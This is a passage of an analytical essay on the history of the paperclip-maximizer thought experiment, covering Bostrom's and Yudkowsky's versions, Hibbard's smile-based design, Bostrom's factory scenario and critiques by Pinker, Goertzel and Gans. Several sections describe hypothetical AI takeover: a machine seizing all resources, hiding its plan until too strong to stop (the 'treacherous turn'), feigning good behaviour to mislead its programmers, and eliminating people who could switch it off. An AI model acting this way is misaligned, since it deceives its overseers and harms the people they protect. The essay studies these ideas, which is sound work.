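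In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his first message on the subject, which he thought he had sent to the Extropians or SL4 mailing list. He said it was about losing control of an AI's utility function, so that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips satisfied it most efficiently. Claude found no sign that anyone had claimed the money. The offer suggests that he did not think the March email was the message he remembered, so either there is an earlier and fuller one, or he has attached a later explanation to an old remark. After twenty years, that would be an ordinary mistake. His recollection is evidence, but he has an interest in the answer, and nothing written at the time has confirmed the part about molecules.

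### Borrowing or coincidence

Both men had the ideas behind the thought experiment well before 2003. In February 1999 Bostrom told the Extropians that people have a right to expect AIs to do better than evolve selfish values "indifferent to human welfare", annihilate us and steal our resources. A month later he joined a thread about Yudkowsky's AI, in which another subscriber could not see why a vastly powerful machine would care about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom answered that if the machine were better off with our atoms, "however slightly", we could all be dead, unless we had been wise enough to make it ethical. The paperclip machine in his 2003 essay kills people for the same reason.

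So each could have come up with the example independently. Claude favored this explanation in its report because the two men used paperclips to make different points. That reason is weak, because people often borrow an example and change its moral. Independent invention would also mean that both happened to choose the same object within a few months. That coincidence is not absurd, since paperclips are a natural choice for a dull product. But both men had written to the same list, and the essay cites Yudkowsky twice, once on confining an AI and once on friendliness, so some contact over the example seems at least as likely.

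It is much harder to say who influenced whom. Bostrom's essay credits Yudkowsky elsewhere but credits nobody for the paperclips. Perhaps Bostrom thought the example was his own, or too slight to need a citation. One LessWrong commenter suggested that Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips so casually because he was alluding to Bostrom's paper. To do that in March 2003, he would have had to see a draft or hear Bostrom talk about it. Bostrom could just as easily have read Yudkowsky's email on the list.

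The credit on LessWrong's encyclopedia page has changed along with these opinions. An early version credits Bostrom with first describing the machine in 2003. Editors later wrote that he and Yudkowsky had first discussed it around that year, and then that Yudkowsky first mentioned it on the Extropians list. The middle version would explain why both men used the example, but it cites no record of their conversations. The last version is correct only if it refers to surviving public messages.

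Yudkowsky has the earliest known public mention, and Bostrom has the earliest known published account of the machine consuming the Earth. Nobody has established which of them thought of it first, whether one took it from the other, or whether both heard it from a third person. A dated draft of the essay from the winter of 2002 to 2003, or an email between the two men from those months, might settle the matter. Whoever was first, Bostrom's essay attributes the outcome to a mistake by well-meaning programmers.

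## From passing remark to standard example, 2004 to 2012

By 2004 Yudkowsky could mention the paperclip machine on SL4 without explaining it. In an exchange with him that February, Henson raised a problem for any AI spread across space. Suppose two galaxies are about to collide, and copies of one AI, millions of light years apart, must each decide which way to move their own galaxy. If both choose the same way, they are like two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping into each other's path. Yudkowsky suggested that each copy keep an identical, simpler "reference mind" and give it only the information that both copies would have. The reference minds would then produce the same plan, and each copy could use its local knowledge to carry out its part. The method works equally well for a friendly AI and for one that makes paperclips, and he used both as examples. By June list members treated the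 machine as an established idea.

Over the next eight years, he and others used the paperclip maximizer to make points he had not made in his 2003 email. But when he explained in detail how a machine might acquire a worthless goal, he used smiles as his example.

### Tiny smiling faces

In a plan for safe machines first published in 2001, Hibbard proposed that simple machines learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as their "innate emotional values". A superintelligence built this way would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not.

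Yudkowsky attacked this plan on SL4 in May 2003, eleven weeks after his paperclip email. He said that drugs would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the plan would appear to work until the machine was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. He was therefore already thinking about how training could produce worthless goals, but the message doesn't mention paperclips and isn't evidence of what he had meant by them in March.

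Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world and learn from it that human happiness involves family, food, freedom and friends. He said that babies love their mothers at first for warmth and milk, and later for much more. He added that he responded to the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

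*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 for a book co-edited by Bostrom and published in 2008, replaced the mannequins with smiling faces. Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network trained to recognize smiling human faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. If so, a superintelligence hard-wired with that network might fill the galaxy with such pictures. He called this a technical failure, meaning that the code runs exactly as the programmers wrote it but doesn't do what they think it does. A hostile critique, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), named the machine the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". Yudkowsky's chapter is also the source of a line that people often attach to the paperclip machine, that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they contain atoms it has other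 uses for.

Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of the mechanism in *Magical Categories* (2008). He began with a story that he had never managed to trace and that may be untrue. In it, Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted 100 new photographs correctly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

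The same thing could happen with smiles. Suppose the trainers show an AI three smiles, labeled positive, and eight other pictures, of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labeled negative. The AI learns a rule that gets all eleven right. Years later, as a superintelligence, it encounters eleven new things, including a fourth smile, two galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to sort these into positive and negative, all consistent with the original labels. In one, only the fourth smile is positive, while in another the molecular faces are too.

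Nothing in the labeled pictures favors the first of these. The AI's choice depends on its learning method's *inductive bias*, the tendency to arrive at some rules rather than others. The trainers would reject the molecular faces at once because they know why they wanted smiles, but the pictures do not contain that knowledge. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, describes the similar trouble people have putting what they want into words.

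If the AI's rule includes the molecular faces, making them is by far the most efficient way to satisfy it, because each one takes little matter and, unlike a person, doesn't need to be fed or kept happy. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, which would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ faces if each took a million atoms.

Testing might not reveal the problem, because a weak AI can produce smiles only by pleasing people. One reader of the essay commented that such an AI would hardly care about the few smiles it earned while it was weak. It would behave well mainly to mislead its programmers until it could make smiles in bulk.

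Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could tell them apart, since comparing the two image files would show that they differ. The issue was whether it would classify them as Hibbard hoped. Yudkowsky imagined someone who trained a network on the tank photographs to detect cloudy days and got a tank detector instead. That person would think the network stupid for detecting tanks rather than clouds, the reverse of the original complaint.

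Hibbard answered that people largely agree about how to classify things, including that a molecular smiley face is not a person, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things the same way. He had also given up the hard-wiring. In his 2004 version, people's expressions of agreement would keep teaching the machine what happiness is, and happiness would reinforce the rest of its behavior. Yudkowsky thought this moved the problem up a level, because the machine could build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

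Hibbard was surely right that a galaxy-conquering AI would know what people mean by a smile. But knowing this would not change its goal if engineers had fixed the goal earlier, when the system was much less capable. His later design handles this problem better because people could correct the machine's idea of happiness as it learned, at least while it was unable or unwilling to stop them.

The example falls between the two readings of the paperclip story. Nobody asked for molecular faces, and training produced the preference for them, as in the training reading. But the superintelligence pursues the reward its makers gave it, so its failure is outer misalignment. Yudkowsky also described a version with no training error. If the AI learned exactly what Hibbard would call a smile, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The only mistake in that version is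 asking for smiles when people wanted happiness.

### A dilemma without sympathy

Ten days after *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky used the paperclip maximizer as an opponent in the *prisoner's dilemma*. This is a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two arrested partners, unable to communicate, must each decide whether to testify against the other. Each faces a year in prison, but testifying takes a year off your own sentence and adds two to your partner's. If both keep silent, they serve one year each, and if both testify, they serve two each. But testifying saves you a year whatever your partner does, so two selfish prisoners will both testify.

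Yudkowsky complained in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) that this story asks people to pretend to be perfectly selfish, which they cannot do. Even moderate sympathy removes the dilemma. Testifying takes one year off your sentence and adds two to your partner's, so you will keep silent if you care more than half as much about your partner's time in prison as about your own.

In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. To produce it, humanity has to work with a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, which can use the substance to make paperclips. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again. Each gets one chance to seize some extra S for itself (defecting) or leave it alone (cooperating), and seizing it destroys part of the supply.

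| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | no lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

The structure is the same as in the prison story. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But sympathy no longer gives the humans a reason to cooperate. By defecting, they save an extra billion lives and deprive the maximizer of two paperclips, so cooperating for its sake would mean valuing a paperclip at more than 500 million lives. Yudkowsky also specified that the machine feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and no hurt at betrayal. Taking the extra S seems right as well as profitable, and the maximizer cares as little about human deaths as we do about its paperclips.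 If both sides defect, three billion people die and the maximizer gets one paperclip, compared with two billion deaths and two paperclips if both cooperate.

The economist Robin Hanson commented that the numbers in such a table should already include everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other player. He said most textbooks explain this, but students keep misunderstanding it. Yudkowsky thought that telling students this worked about as well as telling jurors to ignore hindsight, and that they needed an example in which the numbers really were what they cared about. Hanson agreed that the paperclips made the point clearer, but said he would still teach the version with prisoners first. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments, "I didn't say I would defect," leaving his own choice open.

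### A universe tiled with paperclips

Yudkowsky gave a longer answer to the people who had told him not to stand in the way of superior minds in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He had no objection to a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand, and said the future would look like that if things went right. But he thought a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. By metamorals he meant roughly the standards people use to criticize and improve their morals.

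Yudkowsky argued by taking away one human value at a time. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of discovery or love without caring whether it had discovered or loved anything. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether that is possible. Each mind is close to ours, but each produces a future that most people would find empty. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* entry compares this to dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend.

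Yudkowsky argued that only part of boredom is useful, so a successful mind need not get bored the way humans do. An agent with a hundred ways to spend its time has good reason to try each a few times, but once it knows which is best, it can do that one for the next million years. He considered wanting novelty for its own sake a quirk of human evolution, and expected most possible goal-seeking machines to lack it.

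Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody passes on these values, the result is "moral noise, a universe tiled with paperclips". Here the paperclips stand for whatever fills the universe when nobody has steered it toward anything better. A reader who knew the machine only from this essay would have little reason to imagine a factory owner giving it orders. The usage fits the training reading, although he doesn't explain how training would produce such a goal.

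He admitted that a full defense would draw on about three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he put it off. His examples show that losing certain single values could be ruinous, and he granted that losing others would not be. The examples also depend on one mind controlling everything. If many minds with different gaps in their values shared the future, one that never got bored could not impose its favorite experience on the rest.

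### Clippy

Forum users also turned the machine into a joke. On LessWrong, somebody posted as Clippy, a paperclip maximizer that had not yet made itself superintelligent and so had to talk to humans. The name came from the animated paperclip that offered help to users of Microsoft Office. In its FAQ, Clippy explained, for instance, that longer-lasting paperclips counted for more. The old LessWrong wiki also lists "Clippius Maximus", a Facebook page that commented on current events from a paperclip's point of view. The joke fits the theory fairly well, since a maximizer too weak to take over has reason to be polite. The writer Gwern Branwen named the AI in a 2022 short story Clippy.

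The serious version was spreading too. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject includes a July 2011 report by a user that the novelist who wrote *Robopocalypse* had cited Yudkowsky's scenario. In May 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used the scenario on his blog to answer a question about whether robots without empathy would be psychopaths. He wrote that a paperclip maximizer would destroy the Earth for its iron, but that calling it a psychopath made no more sense than calling a nuclear weapon one.

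### Two assumptions become theses

The thought experiment assumes that a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, and that this goal would lead it to seize everything. Omohundro argued for the second assumption in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected machines to seek energy, matter and survival, because these help with nearly every goal, unless someone designed the machines not to. Retellings often omit that exception.

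Bostrom generalized both assumptions in *The Superintelligent Will* as the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The first implies that the paperclip machine is possible, and the second explains why it would be dangerous. Neither explains how the machine got its goal, so a person can accept both and still prefer either reading of the story.

The case for orthogonality is easiest to see in a machine with one part that searches for plans and another that scores them. If its makers change the scoring to count staples instead of paperclips, the search works as well as before. Hibbard accepted the same division in his quarrel with Yudkowsky, describing reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Bostrom added that a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier to build into a machine than anything like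 human values.

In a comment on Aaronson's post, the mathematician Timothy Gowers doubted that an extremely intelligent machine with one goal could exist, because nothing would stop it from thinking, "Hang on, why do I care so much about paperclips?" Aaronson suggested imagining that the machine had the robot equivalent of an orgasm whenever it made a clip. Plenty of intelligent people know that sex is not the most important thing in life and still pursue it. Gowers replied that this made the machine easy to compare with a human, and Aaronson agreed that it would be no harder to understand than a person with a very unusual fetish.

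*Value is Fragile* suggests a better answer to Gowers's objection. The machine can ask why it cares about paperclips, but it would judge the answer by the number of paperclips, just as it would judge an offer to reprogram it. Human values will not appear from nowhere to correct it. This answer works for a machine with one explicit goal, but the objection is stronger against a machine with several competing goals, which could use some of them to criticize the others, as people do.

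Outsiders found the theses harder to follow than the story. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of the theses he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too "jargony" to be sure about.

Another reader of Aaronson's blog objected to the assumption that such a machine would take everything. The reader argued that greedy agents destroy the surroundings they depend on, so an intelligent machine would count harm to others as a drawback. This is partly right. A machine that needs miners, power stations and customers does better by trading with people than by killing them, but only while it needs them. Suppose a town's workers supply the machine with a million clips a day, and the machine could make ten million a day by putting robots on the same land with the same electricity. Once it can take the town with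 little effort, continuing to trade would mean nine million fewer clips a day.

The reader also proposed subtracting the harm to others from the machine's score. That could work, and it is the kind of deliberate countermeasure Omohundro had in mind. But it changes the machine's final goal, and its designers would have to specify what counts as harm, just as Hibbard had to specify what counts as happiness.

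## The factory version and its critics, 2014 to 2018

One example in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is an AI "designed to manage production in a factory" and "given the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips". It converts the Earth, and then more and more of the observable universe, into paperclips. This passage is the most likely source of the version most people know, in which somebody tells a machine to make paperclips and it goes too far.

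Bostrom changed the makers' intentions as well as the setting. In his 2003 essay, well-meaning programmers tried to build a philanthropic machine and ended up with a paperclip maker. In the book, someone wants paperclips, and Bostrom notes that some of the clips would be "part of the intended outcome". The harm comes from the surplus, or from the factories the machine builds to produce it. Its makers wanted a useful supply of clips but specified the largest possible one. This mismatch is outer misalignment, and it is closer to the instruction reading than anything Bostrom had written about paperclips before.

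Nobody in the passage gives the machine an order, so the problem is not a misunderstanding. An employee told to make as many paperclips as possible would balance that order against the many other things they want. The machine's makers gave it only that one goal.

Bostrom suggests a different origin for such goals in the preceding chapter, and journalists seem to have ignored it. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but very hard to write one that measures human flourishing. A team rushing to get its AI working, and caring little what it does as long as it behaves intelligently, would therefore tend to give it a trivial goal. Paperclips would then be a placeholder that nobody wanted. The goal is as worthless as in the training reading, but it comes from haste rather than from training that went wrong.

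### A million paperclips

The factory illustrates what Bostrom calls "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent fills the reachable universe with equipment that serves its goal and leaves no room for anything people value. Bostrom considers several ways to limit how many clips the machine is asked to make, and thinks each one fails. Throughout, he assumes the machine has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that nobody can stop it.

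Suppose the goal is to make at least one million paperclips, and the machine scores 1 if it has done so and 0 if it hasn't. Its expected score is then the probability that it has succeeded. It can estimate that probability only from evidence, such as counter readings, and a sensible reasoner never treats such evidence as certain. Say that after the first million it puts the chance of having fallen short at one in a thousand, because a counter may have slipped or a batch may be faulty. If it makes some spare clips, that chance drops to one in a million, and its expected score rises from 0.999 to 0.999999. More spares raise it to 0.999999999. Each gain is smaller than the last, but stopping gains nothing, so a machine that always chooses the higher expected score never stops.

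With a goal of exactly one million, extra clips would spoil the result, so the machine checks its count endlessly, like Bostrom's agent that wanted only 32. Recounting with the same cameras and memory soon stops helping, since every count would share their faults. To catch those faults, the machine needs better instruments, or more computing power to consider what it might have overlooked, including the possibility that it hallucinated the whole production run. If the chance of error had fallen to one in a trillion, and turning the Earth into computers would halve it, the machine would do so to gain half a trillionth of a point, because human lives count for nothing in its score.

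A range doesn't help much either. Bostrom considers a goal of between 999,000 and 1,001,000 clips. If the machine aims for the middle and its counter misses one clip in ten thousand, the total will be off by about a hundred, well within the margin of a thousand, so ordinary miscounting hardly matters. But the machine could still be wrong about everything, through false memories for instance, and widening the range does not remove that possibility.

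Bostrom's last attempt keeps the goal but changes how the machine chooses a plan. A *satisficing* agent takes the first plan it finds that is good enough, here one with at least a 95 percent chance of producing the million clips. If building one factory has a 97 percent chance and taking over the planet has a 99.9999 percent chance, both plans pass, and the machine will adopt whichever it thinks of first. That may not be the factory, because a plan that seems natural to people may not occur early to a superintelligence.

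This failure is much less certain than the others. The machine with a goal of exactly a million is bound to keep checking, given its scoring rule and its power. Whether the satisficing machine does something terrible depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it started with small changes to the present situation, it would probably find the plan to run a factory long before it found a plan to conquer the Earth.

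### When checking has a price

The machine keeps checking forever only if checking carries no penalty. Suppose it starts with a one-in-a-thousand doubt about its count, each recount is independent and divides that doubt by a thousand, and its makers subtract one hundred-millionth of a point for each recount.

| Recount | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in expected score | Charge | Does the machine do it? |
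|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million | about 0.001 | 0.00000001 | yes |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | about 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | yes |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | about 0.000000001 | 0.00000001 | no |

The machine stops after two recounts. If it took the same penalty for every tonne of matter it used, it would lose about 6 × 10¹³ points by turning the whole Earth into computers to protect a goal worth one point. The penalty also fixes the satisficing machine, which could then choose the plan with the smallest penalty among those with a 95 percent chance of success, instead of the first such plan.

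Bostrom allows for this, saying that the machine would go on making clips unless its motivation system is of a special kind or its goal penalizes plans with very wide effects on the world. He warns that people find it far easier to convince themselves they have a solution than to find one. Here the difficulty is deciding what the penalty should cover. If the measure were wrong by a factor of a billion, the machine would still leave the planet alone, but if the measure left something out, it might not. If the penalty covered only the factory's own electricity, the machine could do its checking on other people's computers without being penalized.

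A deadline would also end the checking. If the machine's only goal is to have a million clips by midnight, no recount after midnight can change whether it succeeded. Before midnight it would still have reason to seize whatever might help, so a longer deadline would give less protection.

The machine might also hold back because trying to take over the Earth could provoke people into melting down the clips. If its remaining doubt about having met its goal is one in a trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the clips outweighs the benefit of removing that doubt. This restraint works only while people can fight back, which Bostrom's scenario rules out. It also works only if the goal requires the clips to keep existing, since a machine that merely had to make them would lose nothing if the attempt failed.

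In a 2014 series of posts on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, John Danaher admitted that he didn't know what to make of Bostrom's arguments. Bostrom answers each proposed safeguard with some further possibility, however far-fetched, and Danaher found it hard to say what standard of plausibility should apply to a machine much cleverer than we are. The uncertainty about the exact-million argument is fairly narrow. Its logic is sound for a machine that has one goal, meets no opposition and loses nothing by continuing to act, but it is unclear whether anybody would build a machine like that.

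### The story in the newspapers

Journalists left out the recounts and ranges. Chen, who had reported Bostrom's point about inhuman motives fairly in 2014, also described a machine "programmed" with a seemingly harmless goal and reduced the plot to "bad programming, end of the human race". In that article, the danger is a powerful agent that "lacks common sense".

Joel Achenbach's December 2015 Washington Post article about Bostrom also ran in The Week as *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. In it, too, makers program a machine to make paper clips, and it grows more powerful but "never develops human values". The longer reprint in the NZ Herald includes another example from Bostrom, in which engineers program machines never to harm humans, and the machines decide that the best way to obey is to prevent any more humans from being born. That example really is about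 obeying too literally, and a reader who met it soon after the paperclips would naturally take both as the same kind of accident.

In The Economist's June 2016 version, by contrast, an AI "decides to amass" as many paperclips as it can, though nobody asks it to. The article, reproduced in Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips*, has the same stated moral that Bostrom gave in 2003, that AIs need not have human motives. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, who called the scenario "unrealistic" but thought Bostrom was right to ask what AIs would be motivated to do.

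The science writer Michael Shermer, who doubts that AI is an existential threat, credits the example to *Superintelligence*. In his version, an AI designed to make paperclips runs out of raw materials and starts using whatever atoms are available. In October 2017, the browser game *Universal Paperclips* began to spread the story well beyond readers of philosophy.

Bostrom told the story both ways himself, so it would be unfair to blame the change on careless reporters. In a question-and-answer piece for his publisher, Oxford University Press, he described an agent that "wanted to maximize the number of paperclips" and would have reason to eliminate people who could switch it off. He did not say where that want came from. When the writer Martin Ford interviewed him for a book published in 2018, Bostrom said the aim of alignment was for our intentions to shape what AI does, as opposed to a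 "random, unforeseen and unwanted objective cropping up". That worry fits the training reading. Moments later he called the paperclip example a stand-in for failures where "you ask a system to do one thing" and it later goes wrong, which fits the instruction reading. Bostrom evidently worried about both kinds of failure, but by 2018 he was using the paperclips to illustrate the second.

### Knowing and caring

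An obvious objection to the popular version is that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would be clever enough to understand what its owner meant. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument to a large audience in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In his view, the story assumes that people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the machine can master all of physics but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker considers it part of intelligence to interpret an instruction in light of everything else people want.

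Bostrom had answered the point about misunderstanding four years earlier with an example. In it, programmers give an AI the final goal of making us happy, and it finds that the most effective method is to copy our minds into computers and replay one minute of drugged ecstasy forever. Bostrom writes that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but the programmers gave it the goal of making us happy, not the goal of doing what they had in mind.

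People behave like this too. A good tax lawyer knows exactly what legislators meant a law to achieve, and uses that knowledge to find loopholes for clients.

Two machines in the factory could have identical knowledge and still decide differently about turning the nearest town into paperclips. Both correctly predict that the owner would be horrified. The first scores plans by whether the owner would approve, so it drops the idea. The second scores them by the number of clips, and it treats the owner's horror as a practical problem because the owner might switch it off. It therefore hides its plan until it is too strong for anyone to stop, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". A better understanding of people makes the second machine more dangerous, because it can conceal its plan better.

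This refutes the claim that intelligence alone would save us from a badly chosen goal, but much of Pinker's criticism stands. He is right that a machine that merely misunderstood its orders would be unlikely to conquer the world, and several press accounts describe such a machine. In the same interview, Ford summarized the example as a system that "doesn’t consider common sense", which Pinker could fairly dismiss. Pinker's remark about testing is also a good argument against giving an untested system control of a factory, let alone a planet. The treacherous turn is meant to show that testing could mislead, but Danaher thought the idea had problems of its own, since it is hard to see what would count as evidence of good intentions if good behavior does not.

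Danaher also mentions an objection from Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, that the problem assumes one style of AI, which nobody has to build. Bostrom's reply to the point about misunderstanding works only if the machine's goal is separate from its understanding, as a line of code might be. If a machine got its goals from its understanding of what people want, improving that understanding could improve the goals.

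*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) ran a small test of the simplest version of the worry on a language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of human writing. A multiple-choice question described a superintelligent AI with robot bodies that has to comply with its users and has the task of producing as many paperclips as possible. The AI could either take over the world economy or make clips "within reasonable resources". The model chose the reasonable answer, with or without a written list of rules to guide it, even when told that humanity's survival depended on the other. The paper concludes that current models have the common sense not to misread such an instruction, and suggests that this "Paperclip Paradox" might point to a problem with the orthogonality thesis.

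The conclusion about common sense is fair, but the suggestion about orthogonality does not follow, because one well-behaved model doesn't show that an equally clever but badly motivated one is impossible. Also, the test measures whether a model can pick out the acceptable option when it sees both in writing, so a machine of the kind Bostrom describes, which knew what people wanted and didn't care, would pick the same one.

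### The three-headed chicken

Goertzel, who had argued with Yudkowsky about AIXI-tl in 2003 and was building general AI systems himself, criticized the example on different grounds. In a review also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) accepted much of Bostrom's case, including that superintelligence is very likely possible and that it would be as far above us as we are above a mouse. But he thought Bostrom gave too much importance to what is possible "in principle". According to thermodynamics, he wrote, your head could in principle reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, yet nobody worries about that. He argued that the important question is which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in the actual universe.

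He had several reasons for thinking paperclips would not be among them. He argued that "level of intelligence" is a vague notion, and that some kinds of mind may suit some kinds of goal and be hopeless at others. He also argued that people will build an AI, teach it and live with it, and that its successors will develop from there, so it will not be a random pick from all the minds that could exist.

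Goertzel also doubted that goals are a good way to describe an advanced mind. He preferred "open-ended intelligence", an idea put forward by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, in which intelligence grows out of many parts coordinating with one another and with their surroundings, without a goal fixed in advance. Goertzel compared this to growing up, when a child develops new interests rather than just getting better at pursuing a toddler's aims. The goals that programmers give an AI might likewise be useful early on and later abandoned. A system that kept maximizing its original goal whatever it learned would be unable to develop in this way, and Goertzel thought it would lose out to systems free to build successors quite unlike themselves. He therefore found it very unlikely that a superhuman mind would form around "such an extremely stupid goal".

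Goertzel's view resembles Yudkowsky's in 2000, when Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would not do stupid things, but their reasoning differs. Yudkowsky expected the machine to recognize that a goal was stupid, while Goertzel thinks the process that produces great intelligence would rarely produce such a goal alongside it.

Goertzel is right about the chicken, and readers who go from "possible" to "probable" have skipped a step. Bostrom gives a reason for that step when he remarks that trivial goals are easy to program, but this applies to machines whose makers write the goals by hand. Neither of them put a number on the likelihood, and Goertzel said his estimates were intuitive.

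Goertzel's other arguments are less reassuring than he makes them sound. An AI that is not a random mind may still not be the mind its teachers hoped for. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine was not random either, since people chose every picture it learned from. The argument from competition works only if there are competitors, and Bostrom's machine has already outstripped everybody else. And if a developing mind outgrows its early goals, it might outgrow a goal of looking after people as easily as one of making paperclips. Goertzel agreed that a human-level AI with friendly goals would probably lose them if it could modify itself freely, but he disagreed with Bostrom about what would happen next. He thought such a mind might find something better to do elsewhere and leave us alone, and that an AI built to be cooperative would be less likely to fix on a distorted version of its goals.

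He rejects the paperclip scenario but keeps much of the uncertainty it was meant to dramatize. He also loses a way to make predictions, because we can calculate what a machine with one fixed goal would do, but no comparable calculation exists for a mind that keeps changing what it wants.

### A machine with a control problem of its own

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto accepted the paperclip machine's single goal and indifference to people, but argued that it might still hold back. He began with a model of an economy without property rights, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had called the jungle. Everyone in it has a strength, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use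 for more resources ends up with all of them, which is the paperclip apocalypse in economic terms.

An AI would not begin with such strength, however. It starts at zero and has to pay for power out of what it takes. What it has left after reaching strength *y* is:

net resources = everything held by people weaker than *y* − cost of reaching strength *y*

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest people to the strongest, and that reaching strength *y* uses 40*y*² units, where full strength is *y* = 1. At half strength the AI takes 50 units and has used 10, which leaves 40. At full strength it takes all 100 and has used 40, which leaves 60, so it continues to full strength. If reaching strength *y* uses 100*y*² units instead, the AI is left with 25 units at half strength and none at full strength, so it stops halfway and the stronger half of humanity keeps its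 property. The apocalypse therefore happens only if gaining power uses few enough resources. The AI must also be able to supply each step from what it has already gathered, beginning with whatever it can get from the weakest people, perhaps by persuasion or trade.

Gans then makes two assumptions about how an AI becomes more powerful. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialize in particular tasks, much as a firm grows by hiring specialists. The second is that gaining power is one of these specialized tasks. To gain power, the paperclip AI therefore has to activate a second AI whose goal is to accumulate it.

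This puts the paperclip AI in the same position as the people who built it. It would be switching on a stronger AI with different aims and a use for everything the paperclip AI owns. For Gans, a control problem exists under these conditions. The power-seeking AI would take all the resources, including the paperclip AI's, and use them to gain more power. The paperclip AI would then make no clips, when it could otherwise have made some. It is clever enough to foresee this, so it leaves the other AI switched off.

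The paperclip AI can still safely activate AIs that do research, for instance into making clips out of wood, because it can withhold resources from AIs that have no power to take them. A research AI has the same reason not to activate a power-seeking AI, so it won't do so either. The paperclip AI therefore gets its materials by voluntary trade, and nobody is worse off because it exists.

Gans considers two ways the paperclip AI might get around this problem. It might design an obedient helper that would seize resources, hand them over and stop. Gans answers with a version of Bostrom's argument about the million clips. The helper can never be quite certain that it is no longer needed, so it keeps gathering power just in case, consuming materials the paperclip AI needed for clips. Alternatively, the AI might improve itself directly, keeping its original goal and creating no separate agent.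 Gans concedes that if an AI can do this, the threat of apocalypse returns, and says his paper cannot settle whether it can.

That concession matters a great deal because Bostrom expected a superintelligence to rewrite its own code while taking care to preserve its goal. It could also run exact copies of itself on more computers, and since they would share its goal of making paperclips, it would have no conflict of interest to fear. And it could gain power through money, machinery and hired people without creating a new mind.

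Even if both of Gans's assumptions hold, his argument depends on the paperclip AI being certain that the power-seeker will leave it with nothing. Suppose it instead saw one chance in a million that the stronger machine would hand over the Earth's iron. At the same odds, trying to seize the planet beat running the factory by a factor of about five billion, so a machine that cares only about the expected number of clips would take the gamble. It might not need to gamble, since it is free to activate research AIs and could have them work on making a stronger machine obey. In that case, its restraint would last only until they succeeded.

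The idea that a misaligned AI has an alignment problem of its own is more convincing than the guarantee Gans bases on it. If the training reading is right that training tends to leave systems with goals nobody intended, an AI that trains its successor runs the same risk as a human company. That gives it a reason to be careful, but only to protect its paperclips, and people are safer only to the extent that this caution also protects them.

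Gans's argument concerns a world where the strong take what they like. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead assumes a market in which agents bid for the outcomes they prefer and answer for the costs they impose on others. It argues that this market would eventually end runaway paperclip production, because the machine would value each further paperclip less while everyone else would gain more and more by stopping it. The argument depends heavily on the declining value of paperclips, but the machine in the thought experiment values every clip equally. The machine would also have to accept the market's decision, which it has no reason to do once it is stronger than all the other bidders.

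## The paperclip as a public symbol, 2017 to 2026

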